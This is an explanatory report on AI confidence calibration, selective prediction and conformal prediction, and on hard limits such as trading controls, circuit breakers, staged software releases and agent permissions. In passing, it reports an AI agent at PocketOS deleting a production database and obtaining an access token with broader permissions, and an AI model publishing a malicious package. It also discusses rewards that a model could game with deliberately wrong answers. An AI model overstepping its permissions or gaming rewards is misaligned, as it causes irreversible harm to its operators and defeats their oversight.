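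When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling never changes which of two cases has the higher confidence. When there are more, it can change the order, but usually not by much. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, applied temperature scaling to agents answering difficult science questions. It cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14 but left the AUROC at 0.61. Temperature scaling is still useful if the threshold is calculated from costs, because that calculation requires accurate probabilities.

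### Unfamiliar inputs

The fraud detector described earlier assigned near-certainty to its decision about a $5,000 payment, although its training data included no payments above $1,000. A separate check could have caught this by measuring each new case's distance from the training data and withholding the decision if that distance exceeded a set limit. If past payments averaged $300 with a standard deviation of $200, a $5,000 payment is 23.5 standard deviations above the average. For images or text, developers can measure the distance between a neural network's internal representations of the inputs.

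Checks that flag unusual cases can misjudge which decisions are doubtful, because an unusual case isn't necessarily a hard one. An unusually large $5,000 payment may be obvious fraud, while a criminal who copies ordinary spending will pass the check. Simple checks also miss strange combinations of ordinary values, such as two $20 fuel purchases made with the same card, ten minutes apart, in different countries.

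### Disagreement among models

Another approach is to train the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and withhold decisions on which the copies give different answers. Rabanser and Papernot include such ensembles among the methods that can improve the ranking itself. However, an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to run, and it does not flag a mistake that all five make.

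A developer can look for doubtful answers from a language model by running it several times and checking whether the runs agree. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten measures of agreement across eight runs with the confidence an agent stated at the end of a single run. On two sets of web research tasks, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any of the ten measures, and it required one run instead of eight. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, agreement on the meaning of the answer did better than stated confidence.

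Asking a model to check its own answer takes less computation, but the benefit varies. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model, Qwen-7B, answered school science questions. When at most 10% of the answers it gave could be wrong, ranking answers by the average probability of their words let it answer only 0.9% of the questions. Ranking them by a self-check raised this to 46%. On questions about common misconceptions, when the model had to answer 80% of them, the self-check lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%, and ranking answers by the sum of their words' log-probabilities lowered it further.

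### Training for honest confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, then rewarded it with

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

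*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The average score is highest when *q* equals *p*, so a model scores best by reporting its confidence honestly. That score is then *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first term, a model could get a perfect score under the squared penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other penalties can still favor deliberately wrong answers even with the first term included. Under a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores zero.

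Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary training, the model had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. With the new reward, the calibration error was 0.03 and the AUROC was 0.69, so the reward improved both calibration and discrimination. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward.

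On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Calibration learned on one kind of task therefore carries over only partly to another.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports two other problems. In one run, accuracy peaked after about 400 training steps and then fell while the confidence score kept improving. In another, a small model stated only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

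According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), two other recent rewards don't necessarily encourage calibration. A reasonable-looking penalty can encourage overconfidence. Suppose a model's penalty is the absolute difference between its confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model loses 0.42 on average by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%.

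Some developers train the model itself to decline, without a separate threshold. TruthRL, for example, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than declining when the model is more than 50% confident. An owner who needs at least 91% confidence can't simply adjust a setting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that TruthRL's answer rate barely changed even when they retrained the model with different rewards for declining.

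They also found that TruthRL was no better than a good threshold at choosing which questions to decline. About 84% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, and a threshold based on how well repeated answers agreed in meaning did equally well. TruthRL's advantage came from answering more accurately, so they trained models only for accuracy and then added a threshold on a confidence estimate taken from the model's internal state. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, though it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It was 8 to 9 points lower than the average error rates of two other methods that train models to decline.

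### Confidence over a whole task

An agent's confidence can be reliable for each step without being reliable for the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the success of a step may depend on later events, and that the runs still going at step 30 are a different group from those at step 5. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines the right confidence at each step as the chance that the whole task will succeed.

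Zhang, Xiong and Wu of Salesforce score the complete run. Their method uses 48 numbers to summarize the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. These numbers cover how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within steps, how high it was at the start and end, and how long the run was. A logistic formula turns them into a probability of success. A few hundred past runs with known outcomes are enough to set the formula's weights.

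| Test | Calibration error, agent's stated confidence | Calibration error, whole run | AUROC, agent's stated confidence | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Difficult science (GPQA) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The low calibration error in the last row makes the formula look better than it is. The agent usually failed this exam, so a formula can achieve a low error by predicting failure nearly every time. The AUROC of 0.64 means the formula was still poor at picking out the successes.

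The formula also transferred badly to unfamiliar kinds of task. After training on simple factual questions, it had a calibration error of 0.30 to 0.44 on difficult science questions. Training on seven datasets together worked better, with an error of 0.12 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that wasn't in the training data. But its AUROC there was only 0.65, compared with 0.69 for a formula trained on GAIA itself.

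*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested the Salesforce method on three small models doing three kinds of coding task. The method's AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.76 for a predictor that read the model's internal state at each action. In each of the nine combinations of model and task, one of the paper's two internal-state methods did best. Customers of closed commercial models can't use these methods because they don't have access to the model's internal state.

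Most of these scores are available only after the agent has finished, and earlier ones may be much less useful. In Li and colleagues' web research tasks, agents' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run but at most 0.60 halfway through. At the halfway point, the agents were 77% confident on average but eventually succeeded 31% of the time. Li and colleagues think this is partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another, which makes their earlier confidence irrelevant.

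An operator who stopped every run whose confidence was below 90% at the halfway point would catch 96% of failures, but would stop about 93% of all runs. Applying the same threshold at the end of a run would catch 76% of failures and stop just over half of all runs. Restarting after a doubtful final answer also worked better than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider.

A confidence estimate that is informative only at the end of a task is fine for research, where a failed search changes nothing. An agent that can delete a database needs an informative estimate before it acts. Halfway through a task, coding agents' confidence was more informative than research agents', with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, perhaps because coding agents change direction less often.

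### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. It can use the scores of any model, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose a program sends customers' messages to one of 20 departments, and its owner wants the set to miss the right department at most 5% of the time. The owner takes 999 past messages that the program didn't see in training and whose correct department is known. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct department, so a high score means a bad mistake. The owner sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as the cutoff. In general, with *n* cases and a target error of α, the cutoff is the score at position

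(*n* + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up. Here this is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

For a new message, the set contains every department whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.93, the set contains every department with a probability of at least 7%. The program can forward the message if the set contains one department, and refer it to a person if the set contains several or none.

The guarantee holds if the new message is like the old ones, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score has at least a 95% chance of falling in the first 950 places, and the set contains the right department exactly when it does.

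"Like the old ones" here means that every ordering of the 1,000 messages must be equally probable, a condition called exchangeability. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

The 95% is an average over all messages, so the error rate among those the program forwards can be higher than 5%. Suppose the set contains one department for 600 of 1,000 messages, which the program forwards, and more than one for the other 400. All 50 expected misses could be among the 600, which would make 8.3% of the forwarded messages wrong. The owner should therefore also measure the error rate among the cases the program decides alone.

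### When conditions change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the new case is then no longer equally likely to be any of the points in the combined data, so the counting argument fails.

Suppose a house valuation program has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5%. Conformal prediction with 95% coverage would give a range of about 9.8% either way. If the market then slows and every estimate becomes 7 percentage points too high, the range will miss the true price 29% of the time instead of 5%. Nearly all the misses will be in the same direction, and the shift will affect every house the program's owner is buying. The coverage guarantee therefore fails when many errors occur together, which is when they are most likely to cause a systemic failure.

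*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) divides the remedies into two groups. Weighted methods give more influence to past cases that resemble the new conditions. They can restore the guarantee at the moment of decision, but the owner has to know or estimate how conditions have changed. Adaptive methods don't require the owner to know this, and they adjust after misses.

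The best-known adaptive method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. After each case, it updates the error level α that sets the cutoff:

new α = old α + γ × (0.05 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. With γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095 and makes the next set larger, while a success raises α by 0.0005. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so α stays roughly steady only if about one case in 20 is a miss. Gibbs and Candès proved that the method achieves the target rate over long periods no matter how the data change.

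The method limits errors only on average over the long run, so they can still cluster. A 5% target permits 50 misses over 1,000 days, and all of them could come in one crisis. The method also needs the correct outcome soon after each decision. Zillow learned a home's resale price only months after valuing it, so it could have bought thousands of homes before the method could adjust.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on the model's own guesses about the new data instead of waiting for the correct answers. In their image tests, this recovered some of the lost reliability but made the sets of possible answers larger on average. A system that acts only when a set contains one answer would therefore leave more cases undecided.

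### How many cases go undecided

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records. A typical question was whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score, and cases scoring below a threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the thresholds using half of the cases and tested them on the other half, aiming to show with 95% statistical confidence that at least 76% of the final verdicts were right.

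The table covers six of the systems. The last column is inferred from the published figures.

| System | Right without review | AUROC | Sent to a clinician | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 30% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39% | 78% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 62% | 83% |
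| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | none left |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different confidence values, so only full review met the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC but few usable thresholds near the target, and the one selected sent more cases to clinicians than necessary.

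Withholding doubtful cases helped, but not enough for high-stakes decisions. When each of the 16 systems decided only the half of the cases it was most confident about, the best success rate was 84%. If a wrong verdict did ten times as much harm as a right one did good, a system would have to be right 91% of the time to break even, so none of them could justify deciding even half of the cases alone.

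No clinician reviewed the withheld cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, which may be too high if the agent's verdict influences them. The review rates also come from ordinary cases. If a change in the hospital's records lowered confidence everywhere, many more cases would go to clinicians at once, and the queue could grow as Waymo's did.

Work can also be divided according to what the system concludes. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated several ways of sharing liver cancer screening between two AI models and radiologists. In the best one, radiologists checked images in which one model detected no lesion and cases that the other classified as not needing recall. This cut their workload by 54.5% without missing meaningfully more cancers. Radiologists still had to read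 nearly half of the 4,021 images, including ones the software might have called clear with great confidence, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

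## Limits that hold when the decision is wrong

Selective prediction can't catch a mistake that a system makes with high confidence, but other safeguards don't depend on confidence. A cap on how much a program can spend in an hour limits the loss whether the program is 60% sure, 99% sure or computes no probability. The cap will also block some correct decisions, so its owner has to weigh those against the losses it prevents.

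### How much a wrong system can cost

A system that keeps making the same mistake can lose at most

*R* × (*T*₁ + *T*₂)

Here *R* is the highest rate at which the system can do harm, *T*₁ is the time it takes to detect the mistake, and *T*₂ is the time it then takes to stop the system.

Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. At that rate, stopping after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because Knight lost money faster as its positions grew. If Knight had bought at a steady pace and each purchase had pushed the price up by the same amount, its loss would have grown with the square of the time and been about $230,000 after one minute.

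The owner of an automated system can limit the harm from wrong decisions by lowering the rate of harm, stopping the system sooner, or making its actions reversible so that some of the harm can be undone. For example, if a faulty program can pay out $2,000 a minute in wrong refunds and its owner takes 30 minutes to notice and stop it, the program can pay out up to $60,000.

| Change | Largest loss |
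|---|---|
| None | $60,000 |
| Cap refunds at $500 a minute | $15,000 |
| Stop the program within 5 minutes | $10,000 |
| Hold payments so that 80% can be recalled | $12,000 |
| All three | $500 |

The safeguards' effects multiply, so three moderate ones together cut the largest loss by a factor of 120. The owner can use all three without knowing how often the program is wrong.

Stopping sooner doesn't help when a single action does all the harm. The AI agent at PocketOS deleted a production database with one command. Only a limit on what that command could do, or a way to undo it, would have reduced the damage.

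### Limits on orders before they reach the market

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight's staff thought they had satisfied, requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). The systems must also reject orders whose price or size suggests a mistake, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of the financial limits and review all its controls at least once a year.

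A limit on the size of each order isn't enough. Knight's 4 million trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so such a limit would have let them through. A limit on the total position would have worked much better. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the $2 million limit on the account that collected them would have taken effect in about a second if it had automatically blocked further orders.

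WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case against Knight as the SEC's first under the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle, far less than its trading loss.

Brokers still make similar mistakes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a summary of recent inspections by the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that set limits too high for their business or exempted some types of order. Others relied on several control systems without considering the total exposure these allowed. If five systems each allow $10 million, the firm can end up with $50 million of exposure. Some also lacked procedures to ensure that a limit raised for one day went back down afterwards.

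FINRA distinguishes hard blocks, which reject an order outright, from soft blocks, which hold it until an employee decides whether to release it. A soft block lets a firm complete an unusual but genuine trade, but it also brings back the weaknesses of human supervision. FINRA recommends that staff record their reasons and that a supervisor check them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a version of which also applies in the UK, requires a trading system to switch itself off after a preset number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's router traded nearly 19,000 times for each customer order. Even a generous cap of 1,000 trades per order would have stopped it after 212,000 trades, about a twentieth of the total.

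### Kill switches

A kill switch shortens the time between detecting a fault and stopping it. The same European regulation requires a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so it can stop the faulty one and leave the rest running. Knight's staff couldn't quickly find the source of their unwanted trades.

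ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a kill switch to combine software and procedures, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders.

A kill switch helps only after someone or something notices the fault. The regulation requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, by which time Knight's router would have made about 7,500 trades. A person then has to act on the alert. Automatic limits avoid that delay, so a kill switch works best as a second defense.

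Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used a kill switch after ten minutes, it would still have had about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions to close, and closing them too fast would have moved prices again. The European rules therefore also require firms to plan how they will manage open positions after a shutdown, and to be able to shut down without disrupting the market.

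### Price bands on single stocks

Exchanges have their own limits, which apply even when a broker's controls fail. US exchanges introduced automatic pauses for single stocks after the Flash Crash of 2010 and later replaced them with a system of price bands called Limit Up/Limit Down.

The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) system compares each stock's price with its average trade price over the previous five minutes, according to the SEC. For stocks above $3, the price can move 5% either way from that average for the larger ones and 10% for most others, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. A large stock with an average of $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading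 for five minutes and can extend the pause, according to the LULD Plan's official site.

A short wait before pausing trading shows whether a shortage of orders is brief or lasting. If a mistaken sale uses up all the buy orders near the current price, other traders may replace them within seconds, and no pause is needed.

Price bands stop sudden moves better than large but gradual ones, because they are set around a five-minute average that follows the price. If a stock falls steadily by 1% a minute, the average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the stock could lose 45% in an hour without reaching a 5% band. A steady fall would have to be roughly twice as fast to trigger a pause. A program that pushes prices in the wrong direction slowly enough can stay within the bands, and only the broker's own limits will stop it.

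Trading pauses are much more common in a crisis than in calm markets. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that they affected 1.4% of stocks listed on the NYSE or Nasdaq in January 2020 and over 28% that March.

### Market-wide halts and the evidence from March 2020

US exchanges also stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

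These levels came from trial and error. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces them to the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones average fell 22.6% in a day. The first halts used fixed numbers of points, which became smaller percentages as share prices rose. On October 27, 1997, a fall of only 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day with the Dow down 7.2%. The exchanges decided that the limits were too low and raised them to 10%, 20% and 30%. In the Flash Crash the Dow fell about 9% without causing a halt, so the exchanges lowered the limits again.

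The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of COVID-19.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. Prices then fluctuated less from second to second. The opening and reopening auctions combined had about as much volume as normal opening auctions in January, so the halts don't seem to have driven buyers and sellers away.

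The weakest part of the process was that CME stopped futures trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded during those delays over the four days.

Critics worry that trading halts have a "magnet effect", in which prices fall faster as a halt approaches. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain this with a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors can't sell during a halt, so holding shares becomes riskier when one is likely. Some investors sell early to avoid being trapped, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That brings the halt closer, which gives others more reason to sell.

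Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the model's predictions broadly match trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to a halt, price swings and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely. It is hard to know how much of this the halts caused, because markets also tend to be more volatile after large falls.

The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On March 11 the index fell 6.07% before rising again, and on March 16 it fell 12.18% without reaching 13%. But two near misses can't rule out an effect that only makes a halt more likely. The four halts provide little evidence either, since three of them came within six minutes of the opening, after futures prices had already fallen sharply overnight.

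Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts that month, because it showed no obvious signs of dysfunction as it approached them. This is compatible with the Working Group's finding that the halts did no harm. The claim that they calmed the market is harder to accept, because price swings often subside after a sudden shock anyway, and nobody can observe the same days without halts. The exchanges and trading firms in the Working Group were also judging their own rules. Global Trading reported that a study by the exchanges' global trade association similarly found better conditions after the halts.

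### China's four-day experiment

China introduced market-wide trading halts at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

The market hit both limits on the first trading day, January 4, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* The first halt began at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 the first halt began at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed about two minutes after trading resumed. The whole trading day lasted 29 minutes.

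The regulator suspended the system that night. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes the regulator as saying that investors had sold as the index approached the limits, which accelerated the declines. The regulator also said that the halts weren't the main reason for the slump. China's currency had just fallen to a five-year low, and investors expected large shareholders to start selling when a ban expired. The Shanghai Composite rose by almost 2% the next day, but the regulator had also restricted sales by large shareholders, so the rise doesn't show how much the halts had mattered.

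Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that China's trading halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed price adjustments to new information. Analysts told Fortune (2016) that the limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market and trap investors until the next day. In the US, the gap between the first halt and closure is 13 points. Chinese share prices also swing more, so they reach any given limit more often.

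China's design closely resembled the American one that failed in 1997, which halted trading after falls of about 4.5% and 7% and closed the market early after the second. The two failures suggest that how far apart the limits are, and whether the last one closes the market, matter more than whether a market has halts at all.

All these halts are triggered by price, whatever the cause. They were triggered in March 2020, when investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. A halt can give people time to find a faulty program, but it also stops trading at accurate prices.

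### A simple controller in reserve

An aircraft or a robot often can't stop when its controller makes a bad decision, so a backup has to take over. Run-time assurance pairs an advanced controller, which may use a learned model that nobody can fully verify, with a much simpler one that engineers have verified thoroughly. A monitor lets the advanced controller work until its next action might put the machine in a state the simple controller couldn't safely recover from, then switches to the simple controller. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

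Consider a warehouse robot that moves at up to 4 meters a second. Its advanced controller plans efficient routes, and its simple controller only brakes. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the robot by 2 meters a second every second, its stopping distance is

4 × 0.5 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 6 meters

The monitor checks ten times a second, and the robot can move another 0.4 meters between checks. The switching rule therefore triggers the brakes when the nearest obstacle is within 6.4 meters. However badly the advanced controller plans, the robot won't hit a stationary obstacle as long as its brakes and distance sensor work. Halving the robot's top speed would cut its stopping distance to 2 meters and let the advanced controller operate much closer to obstacles.

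The engineers need to verify only the simple controller, the monitor and the switching rule, which is a much smaller job than understanding how the advanced controller reaches its decisions.

In 2014 the US Air Force began using a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls it up hard and returns control to the pilot, who is the "advanced controller" in this case. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

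The designers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then don't impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. The system waits until almost the last moment to take over because frequent unnecessary takeovers would be dangerous in themselves and would make pilots want to switch it off.

Run-time assurance still depends on correct sensing. If the warehouse robot's sensor reads one meter too far, the robot may brake a meter too late and reach the obstacle at 2 meters a second. The designer can add the sensor's largest expected error to the switching distance, but the robot will then brake more often. This added distance doesn't help if the sensor fails completely. The F-16 system can't avoid an obstacle that is missing from its map, and MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX depended just as much on its sensor.

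The method is also harder to apply to software agents. Engineers can calculate where a robot has to brake, but they have no similar formula for the last moment to stop an agent before it sends a damaging e-mail.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Software updates can spread one mistake to millions of machines before anyone notices. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

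CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch in Falcon, the company's program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. A feature added that February compared activity on a computer with rules that CrowdStrike could update at any time. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs for the rules to examine, but the program supplied only 20.

For five months the missing 21st item made no difference, because every rule accepted any value there and the program never had to read it. The tests used the same kind of rule, so they passed. On July 19, one of the new rules required a particular value for that item. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and reached memory it couldn't use. Because this part of Falcon runs at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

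CrowdStrike had a program that checked new rules before release, but that program also assumed there would be 21 items. It missed the mistake because it compared the rules with the definition instead of with what Falcon supplied.

The CrowdStrike failure was an ordinary software fault. The company notes that the rules are separate from Falcon's AI models, and its account mentions no confidence score. But sending an update to every customer at once implies confidence, because it makes sense only if the update is almost certain to be safe. CrowdStrike had little evidence about a rule of this kind.

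CrowdStrike has changed Falcon to check that an item exists before trying to read it, so a rule that refers to a missing item is harmless even if every earlier test misses it. The company has also added tests that try a specific value in every field. It now releases new rules in stages, first to a small group of machines (a canary test) and then to successively wider groups. After each stage it waits and checks for trouble, and it can withdraw the rules if it finds any. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

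If the first stage covers one computer in a thousand, a fault like this one would crash about 8,000 computers instead of 8 million. Rarer faults are harder to catch. A fault that crashes one computer in 10,000 has only a 55% chance of crashing any of the first 8,000, yet it would crash about 800 of the 8 million if it got through.

Rollback works only while the machines can still receive instructions. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but a computer that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, and staff had to repair many by hand. By July 29, ten days later, the number of Falcon installations running on Windows was back to about 99% of its usual level. The staged release has to catch this kind of fault, because withdrawing the file comes too late for the machines that already have it.

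Staging also delays updates, which is an especially serious problem for security software. If an update goes through three one-hour stages, most customers have no protection against a new attack for three hours. A company could shorten the waits for urgent threats, but a rushed update is also more likely to contain a mistake.

### Permissions and undo for AI agents

The same approach suits AI agents because permission limits work outside the model. A server checks an agent's access token before carrying out a command. If the token allows reading but not deleting, the server rejects any delete command, however confident the agent is.

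An agent that handles billing complaints might need to read invoices and issue refunds of up to $50. The $50 limit isn't enough by itself, because the agent could issue thousands of refunds, just as Knight's router made millions of small trades. A second limit of 20 refunds a day caps the daily loss at $1,000. The agent shouldn't be able to change either limit, or to find an access token with more permissions as the agent at PocketOS did.

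Developers can require human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Reid and colleagues describe how to build approval checkpoints into the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and only ten are irreversible, a supervisor can review those ten carefully instead of glancing at all 500. The harness has to classify the actions by fixed rules, because an agent that mistakes a live system for a test copy would also misjudge which actions are dangerous.

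Designers can make many actions reversible. An agent can edit a copy of a file, move data to a trash folder, or save an e-mail as a draft. The undo period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday becomes permanent on Sunday evening, before staff return on Monday. Backups also need to be out of the agent's reach, or one wrong command could delete them along with the data.

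Some actions can't be undone. Removing Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from the public registry wouldn't have removed the copies that other organizations' systems had already installed. Limits on such actions are useful only if they apply beforehand.

There are also fewer ways to limit the damage from a wrong decision when agents deal with other organizations. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organization controls, agents from several organizations that share agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. When one organization controls all the agents, it can stop every agent and restore every file. In the other two cases, someone else's agent may already have acted on the mistake, and only shared rules or infrastructure can contain it.

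### A market-wide switch for faulty AI models

Financial markets are an example of the shared case, because no single firm can stop everyone else's programs. In her June 30 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) of the Bank of England raised the possibility of market-wide limits, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would restrict or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, not a proposed rule. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though that could change quickly.

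Breeden argued that, besides supervising each firm, regulators need to know whether the whole system can observe and contain what many agents do together. She thought a person could not realistically approve every action an agent takes. She also suggested that important firms might need completely separate backup systems, or a way for one institution to take over another's basic functions during a disruption.

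The Bank doesn't seem to have proposed such a switch by early December 2026. Project Logos, its joint market simulation, could test one but was still in progress in June.

A switch that stopped only faulty AI models would be difficult to build. European firms already have to record which algorithm sent each order, but the danger Breeden described comes from many firms' agents responding in the same way. An exchange would therefore have to know which orders depended on the same underlying model, even when firms had adapted it differently. Current halts avoid this problem by stopping all trading, but they also stop everyone who could correct the faulty prices.

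A halt can also trap traders in the middle of a transaction. Suppose an agent buys $100 million of shares and is about to sell futures of the same value to protect itself against a fall. If the switch stops it between the two trades, and the market is 5% lower when trading resumes, it loses $5 million on a position it never meant to hold. If this happened to many firms, they could rush to close their positions after the halt. Stopping only the AI agents could be worse if they supply many of the buy orders. In the Flash Crash, prices fell furthest after many firms' systems had paused at once.

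Trading agents that train on past or simulated halts might also learn to sell just before one. The magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell as a halt approaches, depends on the same kind of anticipation. Varying the limits between firms, as in Kohli's simulation of risk rules, might spread out the selling, but a single market-wide threshold gives everyone a reason to sell at the same time.

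A shared switch can also fail. On June 3, 2024, an error in the price bands wrongly halted trading in about 40 stocks. *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* (Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke, 2024) also describes trades that appeared to show Berkshire Hathaway losing almost all its value. The Consolidated Tape Association, which distributes the bands to the whole market, thought new software might have caused the problem, according to Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes*. It fixed the problem by switching to a second data center that still ran the previous version. UK air traffic control could not do this in 2023 because its backup ran the same program as its primary system.

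The market-wide halts have a similar weakness because they depend on one calculation of the S&P 500, which the Working Group called a "single point of failure" even though its provider runs it in three data centers. The provider said it would arrange for a separate organization to calculate the index independently. A second calculation can reveal an error in the first, but the exchanges then need a rule for when the two disagree. Halting trading only when both show a 7% decline would prevent most false halts, but halting when either one does would make it less likely that trading continues through a real crash.

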